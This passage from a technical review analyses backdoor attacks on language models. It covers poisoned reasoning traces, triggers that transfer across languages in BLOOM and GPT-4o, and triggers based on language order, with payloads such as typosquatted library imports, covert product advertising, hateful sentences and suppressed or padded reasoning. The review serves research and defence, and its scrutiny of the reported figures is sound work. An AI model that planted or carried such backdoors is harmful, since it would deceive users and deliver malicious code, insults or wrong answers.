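| 90 | 1% | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| 180 | 2% | 47.6% | 13.6% |
| 360 | 4% | 52.4% | 59.1% |
| 540 | 6% | 81.0% | 72.7% |

The tests seem to have been very small. Every ASR in the HumanEval-CoT column is a multiple of 1/21, which suggests 21 suitable prompts, and the ASRs in the other column are consistent with 22. If so, 81.0% means 17 successes out of 21. Jin and colleagues report that SABER beat an older attack, BadPre, by 4.76 percentage points, but that would be a difference of one prompt. The rise in ASR with the poisoning rate is more convincing because it appears in both test sets.

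SABER's main measure of clean performance is BLEU, which compares the wording of the helper's reasoning with a reference text. The score was 46.3 at the highest poisoning rate and 46.6 with no poison. BLEU is a poor test for this payload because replacing "greater" with "less" barely changes the wording. The results for finished code are more informative. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved 75.0% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt without a helper, 82.9% with a clean helper and 79.9% with the poisoned one. A developer who compared the poisoned helper with no helper would conclude it was worth using.

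BALD (Jiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same general approach to models that make decisions for agents. Hu and colleagues list its best ASR as over 95% on GPT-3.5, with negligible loss of clean accuracy. They describe the attacker's access as "white-box", which normally means seeing the weights. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-3.5's weights, so the term presumably means that the attacker can fine-tune the model.

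### Changing only the trace

Wrong answers in a dataset are fairly easy to catch if the correct ones are known. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues avoided such detection by altering only the reasoning trace, leaving the question and its correct answer unchanged. The problem itself is the trigger, however the user words it.

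The attack also splits the poison across examples. One set of problems asks for the last three digits of a large product, which is either a factorial or the product of the first x Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers. In a poisoned example, the trace starts on one of these problems, contains a claim that it is equivalent to the next type, and solves that one instead. Some examples link factorials to Fibonacci numbers, others Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, and the rest Lucas to Mersenne numbers. A model that combined all three links would go from factorials to Mersenne numbers, although no single example does.

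Foerster and colleagues added 10 to 70 poisoned examples per link to the 1,000 clean examples in s1K and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined set. They then asked 400 new questions, 100 for each of the four problems.

| Poisoned examples per link | Poisoning rate | Trace ends on a different problem | Answer is about a different problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
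| 10 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 73.0% |
| 30 | 8.3% | 23.75% | 5.5% | 67.25% |
| 50 | 13.0% | 58.0% | 11.75% | 67.5% |
| 70 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14.0% | 68.0% |

At the highest poisoning rate, the attack diverted almost two-thirds of the reasoning traces but only one in seven answers. On two sets of programming problems, it diverted 41.25% and 35.75% of traces but only 9.25% and 8.25% of answers.

The split trigger worked badly even within the traces. At most 3% of the factorial traces reached Mersenne numbers, and none did at the highest poisoning rate. Nearly all the diversions followed a single link that the model had seen in training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that an attacker can assemble a complicated backdoor from harmless-looking parts.

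Clean accuracy did not fall on two of three standard benchmarks. The most heavily poisoned model scored 89.8% on a 500-question mathematics test and 57.6% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), compared with 89.0% and 54.0% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, it scored 33.3% compared with 43.3%, but that test has only 30 questions, so the difference is three answers.

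### Why the answers usually survived

Diverted traces rose from none to almost 64%, yet correct answers fell by only five points, partly because of a coincidence in the chosen problems. For any x of 15 or more, the factorial and the Fibonacci product both end in three zeros, so a model that solves the wrong problem can still give the right number. The share of answers about a different problem is therefore a better measure of recovery. That share was still low, so recovery from diverted traces was common.

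Foerster and colleagues attribute it partly to self-correction, where the model detects a contradiction and returns to the original question. But they found an explicit discussion of the contradiction in only 17 of 680 cases, and in one of these the discussion led the model to the wrong problem. Usually the trace solved the wrong problem without disputing the false link, and the answer then solved the original problem as if the trace were absent.

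The output format may partly explain this. The model opens its reasoning with one special marker and its answer with another. In some outputs it repeated these markers by mistake, and its line of reasoning often changed after each one. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate the poisoned logic with the first marker and normal logic with the second. To test this, they added an artificial marker to the start of both the poisoned reasoning and the answer. The share of diverted answers rose from 14% to 19.25%, even though the share of diverted traces fell slightly.

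The training data probably contributed even more. In every poisoned example, a correct answer follows reasoning about the wrong problem. A model that imitates these examples well should also reason about the wrong problem and then answer correctly, and most of the time it did. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their additional experiments supports it. When they also changed the answers in the examples for the last link, 84% of the answers to that problem went wrong. For the other links, where the answers in the examples were still correct, the error rate was still about 14%.

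The models recovered from corrupted steps, but much of this robustness may have come from the attacker's decision to leave the answers unchanged. A reasoning model may not catch a poisoned step when the final answer in the training example supports it.

Summaries of the paper can obscure this. The survey by Hu and colleagues lists the attack with an ASR of over 80% and describes its effect as "logical corruption". The figure seems to refer to the traces, since 85% of them were diverted, excluding the last problem, which had no onward link. It can't refer to the final answers.

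### Poisoning one task to affect another

*Thought-Transfer* also leaves the questions and answers unchanged, but has much higher success rates. The poisoned examples are mostly organic chemistry problems with correct solutions. Somewhere in each reasoning trace, the text turns to another subject and includes the attacker's payload, such as a product recommendation. The trained model later produces the payload when a user asks about that subject.

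Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on s1K after poisoning 10 of its 1,000 traces. For a fifth payload, they poisoned 200 of 20,000 programming examples. They tested each payload on 100 questions about the target subject.

| Payload | Examples altered | Questions that should activate it | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import a library whose name is one character off a popular one | Programming | Writing a web scraper | 98% |
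| Recommend a fictional textbook | Organic chemistry | Chemistry study materials | 79% |
| Recommend a particular VPN service (a tool for private browsing) | Organic chemistry | Online privacy | 69% |
| Describe aromaticity, a basic concept in chemistry, too narrowly | Organic chemistry | Aromaticity | 43% |
| Claim that VPNs give complete anonymity | Organic chemistry | Online privacy | 22% |

The textbook recommendation never appeared in answers to 100 questions on other subjects, so the attack fits the definition of a backdoor, with the question's subject as its trigger. The library payload is the most worrying because an attacker could publish malicious software under the almost-correct name and wait for programmers to run the model's code.

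Only the questions in the training tasks are unrelated to online privacy. The poisoned traces discuss it and name the VPN service, so the model has seen the payload in the context of its target subject. This is still useful to an attacker, because someone checking a chemistry dataset wouldn't expect to find a VPN advertisement. The result is less surprising, though, than if reasoning about chemistry alone had changed the model's advice on privacy.

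The poisoned models also did well on benchmarks. The model poisoned with the VPN recommendation scored 88.2% on MATH-500 and 51.0% on GPQA, compared with 78.0% and 39.4% for the original model. Chaudhari and colleagues emphasise that these gains would encourage people to use the dataset. That is fair, but the original model hadn't been trained on any traces, so the gains come from the reasoning data in general. The poisoning rate made little difference to the scores.

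The backdoor was also hard to train away. Further fine-tuning on clean traces lowered one poisoned model's attack success rate (ASR) only from 81% to 80%. In a 3-billion-parameter model, two rounds of preference training on pairs of better and worse solutions lowered the ASR from 60% to 51%, but this wasn't a practical fix because it also lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 63.8% to 51.2%.

Letting the model reason for longer didn't reliably weaken the attack either. The model recommended the textbook about 80% of the time regardless of the token limit. For the false claim about aromaticity, the attack success rate fell by 12% as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then rose again at 4,096 and above. Chaudhari and colleagues interpret this as the model first correcting itself, then undoing the correction as it reasoned further.

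### Why the success rates differ so much

The ASRs in these studies range from 14% to 98%, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Poisoning rate | What counts as success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowCoT | Question, trace, answer and the model's internals | Not a useful measure, as the attacker controls the model | Any wrong answer | Up to 94.4% |
| SABER | Request and trace | 6% | The helper writes the intended false reasoning | 81% |
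| Foerster and colleagues | Trace | 17.4% | The answer is about a different problem | 14% |
| Foerster and colleagues, with altered answers for one link | Trace and answer | Similar | The same | 84% for that problem |
| *Thought-Transfer*, textbook | Trace | 1% | The answer recommends the book | 79% |
| *Thought-Transfer*, VPN anonymity | Trace | 1% | The answer contains the false claim | 22% |

An additional experiment by Foerster and colleagues suggests that success depends on whether the rest of the training example supports the payload. A higher poisoning rate doesn't explain the differences, since their trace-only attack used 17 times the rate of *Thought-Transfer* and usually failed. In ShadowCoT the wrong answer follows from the flawed trace, so the whole example supports the payload. SABER's success depends on the reasoning alone, and no correct answer in the training data contradicts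 it.

*Thought-Transfer* keeps the correct answers in its training examples, but those examples cover different questions from the ones the attack targets. A correct solution to a chemistry problem doesn't train the model against recommending a VPN when someone asks about privacy. By contrast, the trace-only attack by Foerster and colleagues had to change the model's answer to the same problem that its training examples answered correctly.

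The payload also affects how often the attack succeeds. A book recommendation can be added to an otherwise good answer, while the false claims about aromaticity and VPNs conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. Chaudhari and colleagues offer the same explanation for why the false claims succeeded less often. The studies also differ in their models and tasks, so none of this is a controlled comparison, apart from the experiment with altered answers. But this explanation fits the results better than the idea that reasoning models are generally robust or generally vulnerable.

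### Backdoors that suppress reasoning

Some payloads change how much the model reasons instead of what it concludes. BoT ("Breaking of Thought"; Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes a reasoning model skip its trace. In the poisoned examples, the question contains a trigger and the answer follows immediately, with no trace. Hu and colleagues report an attack success rate of over 95% on DeepSeek-R1 models, with a loss of clean accuracy below 2%. Zhu and colleagues also have a version that needs no training. It adds a specially chosen ending to the user's prompt and succeeds over 90% of the time.

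The ASR here is the share of triggered questions on which the model skips its reasoning, and many of its answers may still be right. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of problems correctly with reasoning and 60% without it. At an ASR of 95%, accuracy on triggered problems falls to 61.5% (0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 90%). Accuracy on easy questions may barely fall, so the damage depends heavily on what people use the model for.

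A user who normally sees the trace would notice if it were missing, but many products hide it or show only a summary, and a quick answer to a simple question isn't suspicious. The wrong answers also look like ordinary mistakes, because the attacker doesn't choose them.

### Backdoors that inflate reasoning

The opposite payload makes the model reason for much longer than it needs to. BadReasoner (Yi et al., 2025) lets the attacker control the length of the trace, which increases with the number of times the trigger appears. Hu and colleagues list an attack success rate of over 95% on DeepSeek-R1 models, with a negligible loss of clean accuracy.

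*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested a similar attack on six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The attacker adds a stilted instruction to the question as the trigger, puts a long, fluent but useless passage before the normal trace, and leaves the answer unchanged. In one example, the reasoning for a problem grew from 310 tokens to 10,038.

The headline result is a trace more than 17 times longer on MATH-500, which is near the top of the range. With the longer of two padding lengths, the results were:

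| Model | MATH-500: length of trace | MATH-500: change in accuracy with trigger | GSM8K: length of trace | GSM8K: change in accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 17.6 times | −37.1% | 62.6 times | −81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 14.9 times | −8.4% | 63.9 times | −5.3% |
| OpenR1-Qwen 7B | 10.7 times | −9.1% | 51.3 times | −26.7% |
| Light-R1-DS 7B | 16.4 times | −23.1% | 57.4 times | −85.7% |
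| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 17.1 times | 0% | 54.8 times | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 12.1 times | −7.7% | 59.6 times | 0% |

The ratios are higher on GSM8K mainly because its problems are easier and their normal traces are shorter. If the normal trace has L tokens and the padding adds P, the triggered trace is 1 + P/L times as long. Padding of 9,000 tokens makes a 1,000-token trace 10 times as long and a 250-token trace 37 times as long. The extra computation is the same in both cases, so the number of added tokens measures it better than the ratio does.

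Liu and colleagues' description of the attack as preserving the final answer is true of the 14-billion-parameter model in the table and roughly true of the largest one, but wrong for several of the smaller models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model and Light-R1 lost most of their accuracy on GSM8K. For those models, the attack both wastes computation and causes wrong answers, which makes it more harmful but also much easier to notice.

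The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% for every model with the longer padding, but a response only had to be more than twice the usual length to count as a success. Clean accuracy often didn't change, although with the shorter padding it moved by as much as 13.3% on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues also used high poisoning rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Even the 10% rate gave an ASR of 100% on MATH-500, but this doesn't show whether 1% would be enough.

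Longer traces give a company that runs its own model higher computing bills and slower responses, and the same hardware serves fewer users. An attacker can cause this harm by sending the trigger themselves, but if the company charges by the token, the attacker pays for the extra tokens. The attack makes most sense against a free or flat-rate service, or if the attacker can get the trigger into other people's questions.

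## Poisoning one language and triggering in another

In the attacks described so far, the poison and the trigger are in the same language. With cross-lingual transfer, the backdoor also works in languages whose training examples the attacker did not poison. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, had already warned about backdoors in translation systems, particularly for low-resource languages, which have little training text. For general-purpose language models, reported transfer ranges from near-perfect to none.

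### How a rule crosses from one language to another

A language model represents text as vectors (lists of numbers), which each layer updates in turn. A multilingual model shares its parameters across languages, so it tends to produce similar vectors for sentences that have the same meaning in different languages.

A simplified picture shows how a backdoor can benefit from this overlap. Let h(x) be the model's internal vector for a request x. Suppose that training on poisoned French examples teaches the model a direction w and a threshold b, and that it produces the payload when

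w · h(x) > b

Suppose the backdoor activates when a request scores above 0.5. An ordinary request scores 0.1, and the French trigger adds 0.8. If the Chinese translation of the trigger has 90% of the French trigger's effect, the score is 0.1 + 0.72 = 0.82 and the backdoor activates. In a language the model handles poorly, the translation might have only 30% of the effect. The score is then 0.1 + 0.24 = 0.34, and the model answers normally.

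Real backdoors are unlikely to be this simple, and the model must produce the payload as well as recognise the trigger. If the payload is a fixed sentence, the model can output the same text whatever language the user writes in, but a refusal in the user's own language has to be worded differently for each language.

He and colleagues looked for shared representations in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, by plotting its internal state at the last token of each triggered request, just before the response. In unpoisoned languages, requests that activated the backdoor were closer to those in the poisoned languages than requests that failed to activate it. This is weak evidence about the cause, though, because a model about to write the same refusal will probably be in a similar state however it got there.

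Models without a backdoor provide better evidence. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work on refusal directions, which are directions in a model's internal vectors linked to refusing a request. That work found that directions extracted from English worked almost perfectly in other languages, and that the directions for different languages were nearly parallel. If a model already uses much the same direction for refusal in every language, refusal should be an especially easy payload to transfer.

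### Translated triggers in BLOOM

He and colleagues call their attack TUBA. They trained the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on 60,000 instructions with responses, 5,000 in each of six European and six Asian languages. In the simplest tests, they altered 20% of one language's examples, or 1.7% of all the data. The trigger was a short, innocuous sentence at the end of the request. At test time, they translated the trigger into the language of the request, so the model had never seen that wording paired with the payload.

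When the payload was a fixed hateful sentence, the ASR in the poisoned language was above 99%. When only one language was poisoned, the attack transferred unevenly to others. Poisoning Chinese, for example, gave an ASR above 50% in English and Vietnamese.

Poisoning one European and one Asian language together worked much better, though it also doubled the poisoned share of the data to about 3.3%. With Portuguese and Vietnamese poisoned, the ASR averaged 71.3% across all 12 languages, including those two, and exceeded 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. If the ASR was near 100% in both poisoned languages, it averaged about 66% in the other ten.

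He and colleagues give a full breakdown for another pair, Spanish and Indonesian. The table leaves out those two languages, and its last row is recalculated without them.

| Language of the request | Hateful sentence | Refusal in English | Refusal in the user's language | Brand name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| French | 98.7% | 99.2% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Portuguese | 96.3% | 99.8% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
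| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 99.2% |
| Chinese | 92.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 82.3% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| German | 0.0% | 60.2% | 21.5% | 1.7% |
| Japanese | 8.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Korean | 2.0% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Thai | 0.5% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Average of the ten | 53.9% | 69.7% | 49.0% | 50.2% |

Few individual languages are close to the averages. For the hateful sentence, the first five languages average 96% and the last five 11%. He and colleagues attribute the weak results to BLOOM's pretraining data, which didn't include Russian, German, Japanese, Korean or Thai. This fits the idea that a translated trigger has little effect in a language the model handles poorly.

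This can't be the whole explanation, because the ASR in Russian ranged from 2% to 82% depending on the payload. For the hateful sentence, it was above 98% when the poison was in Portuguese and Vietnamese. The payload's language also matters. In all ten languages, the model was less likely to refuse in the user's language than in English.

Smaller amounts of poison still worked. With 5% of the examples altered in each of two languages, or 0.8% of all the data, the average ASR was above 65% for refusals in English and above 40% for the hateful sentence. (Both averages include the poisoned languages.)

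Clean accuracy barely changed on most of four multilingual benchmarks, but BLOOM's accuracy was already low on some of them. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and guessing would score about 33%. In Thai, the clean model scored 38.5% and the backdoored ones scored between 34.9% and 36.7%.

### GPT-4o: almost every language

He and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The main payload was a refusal in the user's language, because OpenAI's safeguards block hate speech.

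Poisoning only French gave GPT-4o an average attack success rate of 99.5% across the 12 languages, and poisoning only Chinese gave 99.7%. These averages include the poisoned language, but they are so high that excluding it would make almost no difference. On GPT-3.5, poisoning only Chinese gave an average of 88.7%.

The two models differed most when the poison was in Thai. In GPT-3.5, the backdoor worked in Thai, but its average ASR in the other languages was only 3.7%. In GPT-4o, that average was 95.0%. Transfer into Thai was also higher in GPT-4o, at 99.4% compared with 66.1% in GPT-3.5.

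These tests used a much higher proportion of poisoned data than the BLOOM tests. He and colleagues fine-tuned the OpenAI models only on the poisoned language, so the altered examples made up 20% of the fine-tuning data instead of 1.7% or 3.3%. The models also saw no clean examples in the other 11 languages, and such examples might have weakened the backdoor there. GPT-4o's near-perfect results therefore don't show how well the attack would work if someone added poisoned French examples to a large multilingual dataset.

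A further test covered responses in 26 languages, with an average ASR of 99%. The request and its trigger were always in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and the user asked for a response in another language. The test shows that GPT-4o could produce the payload in nearly any language once it had recognised the trigger, not that the trigger works in 26 languages. ASR was lowest for responses in Yoruba, at 95.7% with French poison and 88.7% with Chinese, while every other language was above 98%.

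### Names and topics as triggers

An odd extra sentence at the end of a request might attract attention, so He and colleagues also tried two triggers that occur naturally, the name Obama and the topic of sport. After French poisoning, both triggers had a near-perfect ASR on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in all the languages tested, including some with different scripts. Chinese poisoning gave similar results.

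These triggers transfer only if the model recognises the same person or topic in different words. GPT-4o seems to recognise the trigger sentence in different words too, since rewording it left the attack success rate above 95%.

BLOOM's results were less uniform. With sport as the trigger and poison in Spanish and Indonesian, the ASR for the hateful sentence averaged 80% over the ten unpoisoned languages, compared with 54% for the trigger sentence. In Japanese it rose from 8.0% to 98.5%. But in Indonesian, one of the poisoned languages, it was only 9.0%, which is strange enough to suggest an error in the experiment or the table.

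The topic trigger would affect ordinary users without any help from the attacker. It would also be hard to keep secret, since anyone who asked a few questions about football would see the refusals.

### A single rare token in a toxicity classifier

In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) tested transfer in a much narrower task. They fine-tuned three open models to sort sentences in English, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi into four levels of toxicity, from "not toxic" to "highly toxic".

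The attacker inserted a rare, meaningless two-letter token into neutral sentences in one language and changed their labels to toxic. The trigger was the same token in every language rather than a translation. In the main experiment, 800 altered sentences made up 3.3% of the training data. This implies about 24,000 sentences in total, or 4,000 per language, so the attacker altered about a fifth of one language's examples, much as in TUBA.

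Beniwal and colleagues report average ASRs of 71.6% for Gemma 7B, 18.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.5% for Aya Expanse 8B as measures of cross-lingual transfer. But each average covers all 36 combinations of poisoned language and test language, including six in which the two are the same. Those six show only that the backdoor works in the language that was poisoned.

If D is the average ASR in the poisoned language and T is the average in the other five, the reported figure is

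(6D + 30T) / 36

A backdoor that worked perfectly in its own language and never transferred would score 16.7%, which is higher than Aya's reported average. Separating the two parts gives:

| Model | Reported average | Poisoned language only (D) | Other languages only (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 71.6% | 97.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 13.5% | 74.8% | 1.2% |

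Transfer was strong in Gemma, limited in Llama and nearly absent in Aya. Without poisoning, all three models had attack success rates below 1%, so Llama's 10.9% is a real but small effect.

Even in Gemma, transfer depended heavily on which language the attacker poisoned. The average ASR in the other five languages was 94% after poisoning English or Spanish, 82% after Italian, 65% after German and 63% after Portuguese. Poisoning Hindi gave an average of only 0.9% in the other languages, although the backdoor worked on 86.6% of triggered Hindi sentences.

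Transfer in the opposite direction was strong, with an average ASR of 78.5% in Hindi when the poison was in one of the five European languages. Distance between Hindi and the other languages inside the model would not by itself explain this asymmetry, since it would predict weak transfer both ways. The model may have learned from the Hindi poison to react to Latin letters in a Hindi sentence, a rule that would be useless in languages that normally use Latin letters. But this explanation would have to apply only to Gemma, since Hindi poison in Llama transferred at 17%, better than Spanish, German or Portuguese poison did.

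Beniwal and colleagues also wrote the trigger in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and concluded that similarity between scripts doesn't affect transfer. Their figures contradict this, since Gemma's average transfer into Hindi fell from 78.5% to 0.4% with the Devanagari version. The results for the other five languages are identical in both tables, so the drop looks much smaller in an overall average. The model seems to have learned to respond to a particular string of characters, but not to a transliteration of it.

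### More poison, less transfer

Gemma's strong result also depends on the amount of poison, though in an unexpected way. These are the averages excluding the poisoned language for all three amounts, along with a test that used "Google" as the trigger.

| Model | Rare token, 2.5% poisoned | Rare token, 3.3% poisoned | Rare token, 4.2% poisoned | "Google", 4.2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 57.8% | 66.4% | 13.8% | 14.5% |
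| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0% | 10.9% | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

When English was the poisoned language, Gemma's transfer fell from 94% to 1.5% as the poisoning rate rose from 3.3% to 4.2%. It's hard to see why 200 more poisoned sentences would cause this, so a difference in training is more likely. Beniwal and colleagues searched over several training settings, including two learning rates a factor of ten apart, and the chosen settings may have varied between runs.

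The clean accuracies support the same conclusion. Gemma averaged 59% across the six languages without poisoning and 78% after English poisoning at the 3.3% rate. Poisoning shouldn't make a toxicity classifier 19 points more accurate, so the two versions probably didn't receive comparable training. Gemma's 66% is therefore evidence that transfer can be strong, but not a reliable estimate of how strong it usually is.

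Poisoning also reduced clean accuracy in the poisoned language. At the highest poisoning rate, Aya's clean accuracy in English fell from 85.8% to 69.8% when English was poisoned, while its accuracy in Spanish, German, Italian and Hindi changed by less than one percentage point. The same happened with the other poisoned languages. A developer who tested each language separately would have a good chance of spotting the problem.

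### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference between the studies is the trigger, which was a translated sentence in TUBA and a fixed token in the toxicity study. A fixed trigger should have made transfer easier. When TUBA used the English trigger sentence in every language instead of translating it, BLOOM's average attack success rate rose above 95% for three of the four payloads. The fourth required BLOOM to refuse in the user's language, but it mostly refused in Spanish or Indonesian, the languages of the poisoned examples.

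A fixed string is easier to transfer between languages because the model doesn't have to connect different wordings. But a translated trigger, a name or a topic is more useful to the attacker afterwards, because users can set it off by writing normally in their own language, whereas someone has to insert a fixed token.

The form of the output doesn't explain the gap either. TUBA's models wrote free text, while the toxicity classifiers chose from four English labels, whatever language the sentence was in. BLOOM's results suggest that a payload transfers more easily when it is in one fixed language than when the model must express it in the user's language.

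The remaining differences between the studies are the models and how the researchers trained them. On the model families that both studies tested, the results are closer than the headline figures. TUBA had an average ASR of 95% on Gemma across three payloads, and Gemma was also the most vulnerable model in the toxicity study. On Llama 3, TUBA's average was below 12% for both the hateful sentence and refusals in English, and Llama 3.1 had a transfer rate of 10.9% in the toxicity study.

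The two low Llama results mean slightly different things. In the toxicity study, the backdoor worked fairly well in the poisoned language but failed to transfer to others. Under TUBA, Llama 3 rarely produced the expected English payload even in the poisoned languages. It tended to write the hateful sentence or refusal in another language, and the scoring didn't count those responses. Counting them raised its ASR considerably, but it still trailed the other models.

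Training method is another plausible cause. Beniwal and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which change a model less than full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that LoRA couldn't reliably plant a different backdoor, aimed at agents, in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, so they switched to full fine-tuning. But Gemma's results show that LoRA doesn't always prevent transfer. The simplest way to test this explanation would be to run both attacks on the same model with the same training settings, which nobody has done.

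### Do more capable models transfer backdoors more readily?

He and colleagues report that larger models are more vulnerable. In their tests, the attack success rate rose with size across four versions of BLOOM, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and nearly doubled for refusals in the user's language. GPT-4o was also more vulnerable than GPT-3.5. The published version of their study adds Qwen2.5 to the affected models, alongside Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma.

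The BLOOM comparison is the easiest to interpret because the models differ mainly in size. The OpenAI comparison is harder because outsiders can't see how the company's fine-tuning service trains each model.

Comparisons between model families don't support the claim. He and colleagues point out that Llama 3 beats Gemma on several public benchmarks, yet was much less vulnerable to most of their attacks. Aya Expanse fits the claim even less well. Its developers built it specifically to work in many languages, yet the backdoor hardly transferred at all.

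The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a model needs a reasonable grasp of a language before a backdoor can work in it. GPT-4o's better Thai probably explains much of its greater vulnerability in that language, but a model with good Thai won't necessarily pick up the backdoor.

Li and colleagues retested TUBA in 2026 on newer, smaller models: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 billion. They used 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French, and altered 200 of the examples in either English or Chinese. The attack was meant to make the models mention a restaurant chain. Its success rate was 0% in all 24 cross-lingual tests. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' multilingual abilities were too weak for the backdoor to transfer.

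This was a poor test of transfer, because the backdoor sometimes barely worked even in the poisoned language. When the poisoned examples were in English, the 3-billion-parameter Llama mentioned the brand in only 0.7% or 1.0% of its English responses, depending on how the researchers had written those examples.

Li and colleagues also describe changing the responses but don't mention a trigger in the requests. If there was none, a model that imitated its English data perfectly would mention the brand at random in about 10% of English responses. That would differ from TUBA, which trains the model to connect a particular sentence with the payload. Small size alone shouldn't have prevented transfer, because BLOOM's smallest version had about half the ASR of the largest for refusals in the user's language. That ASR was too high to come from the two poisoned languages alone.

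The newest model in any of these experiments is Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, so the claim about capability has not been tested directly on recent frontier models.

### Poison in low-resource languages

Attackers have good reason to poison data that few people check. He and colleagues note that web datasets for low-resource languages are often full of bad text, and that developers design most data filters for widely used languages. If a backdoor planted in a low-resource language also works in English, the attacker can affect many users by poisoning a small, poorly checked part of the data.

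Most of the experiments don't test low-resource languages. The 12 languages in TUBA and the six in the toxicity study all have many millions of speakers and plenty of text online. Both teams call for tests on more low-resource languages. Yoruba appears only as a response language, so the result shows that GPT-4o can refuse in Yoruba but doesn't show that a backdoor would spread from poisoned Yoruba data to English.

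The closest available cases are languages that a particular model handles badly, and they give mixed results. In GPT-3.5, a backdoor planted in Thai barely transferred to other languages. But in BLOOM, Russian and Japanese were among the more effective languages to poison, although neither was in the pretraining data. Limited knowledge of a language therefore seems to prevent backdoors from transferring to that language more reliably than it prevents them from transferring from it to others.

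*Minionese*, a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan, reports that fine-tuning on harmless data in a new, low-resource language was enough to make a model comply with harmful requests. This isn't a backdoor, because it needs no trigger, but it shows that training in such a language can change a model's behaviour in ways that checking the data's content wouldn't predict.

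## Language itself as the trigger

In the cross-lingual attacks above, the trigger is still a word, a sentence or a topic. In other attacks, the trigger is the language of the text. It can be the order in which several languages appear, or just the use of German, so the text needs no unusual word that a filter could remove.

### The order of languages in a text

In *CL-Attack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor that activates when the parts of a text are in particular languages in a particular order, whatever the content. In most of their tests, the order was Chinese, English, German. To plant the backdoor, the attacker translates the parts of a training example to fit the order and changes the answer.

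They fine-tuned three open models on 4,000 examples for each of three tasks. In SST-2, the model judges whether an English film review is positive. In MARC, it predicts the star rating that goes with an Amazon review, and in MLQA, it answers questions about a passage. They poisoned 5% of the examples, or about 200 per task. The table gives clean performance without and then with the backdoor. For MARC, this is the average error in stars, so lower is better. For MLQA, it is an F1 score for overlap with the words of the correct answer.

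| Model | SST-2: ASR | SST-2: clean accuracy | MARC: ASR | MARC: average error | MLQA: ASR | MLQA: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 94.5%, then 94.5% | 100% | 0.485, then 0.475 | 100% | 0.656, then 0.655 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 96.0%, then 96.0% | 100% | 0.410, then 0.400 | 91.0% | 0.665, then 0.676 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 100% | 96.0%, then 96.0% | 100% | 0.470, then 0.500 | 92.5% | 0.579, then 0.531 |

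The attack success rates (ASRs) are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 test inputs per task, so the true failure rate could be about 1% even where the reported ASR is 100%. Llama's ASR on MLQA stayed above 90% at poisoning rates above 3%.

Zheng and colleagues report an ASR of exactly 0% on every task for models without a backdoor, which is stranger. The clean star-rating models were wrong by 0.4 to 0.5 stars on average, so they should sometimes have given the attacker's rating by mistake, like the clean twin in the toy example. Either the payload was an output that the task never normally produces, or the zeros were assumed rather than measured.

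The trigger was also precise. When Zheng and colleagues replaced one of the three languages, removed one or swapped two, Llama's ASR fell from 100% to 0% on all three tasks. Using different translation software made no difference. The training data doesn't seem to require such a precise trigger. The clean examples they describe are each in a single language, so the model could have treated any mixture of languages as the trigger.

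Such a precise trigger rarely activates by accident, but someone has to write text that contains it. The film reviews in SST-2 average about 12 tokens, and people don't usually write reviews that short in three languages. A long prompt could more plausibly contain three, with instructions in one language, examples in another and a question in a third. Two-language orders also had ASRs of 99–100%, and many people's work would naturally include an order such as English followed by Chinese. The attacker then wouldn't need to supply the trigger, but ordinary bilingual users would soon discover the backdoor.

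Zheng and colleagues report that their poisoned texts are more fluent than those with other kinds of trigger, but they translated the texts into English before measuring fluency. The score therefore shows that the individual sentences read well, but doesn't measure whether the mixture of languages looks normal. Translating a text into one language also counters the attack, because it removes the order of languages that serves as the trigger.

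### A whole language as the trigger

*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language as the trigger. If the trigger is German, German speakers get the payload and everyone else should get normal answers. The assumed attacker publishes the model to harm or provoke one group of people. The two payloads were a sentence insulting the intelligence of the language's speakers and a fixed wrong answer.

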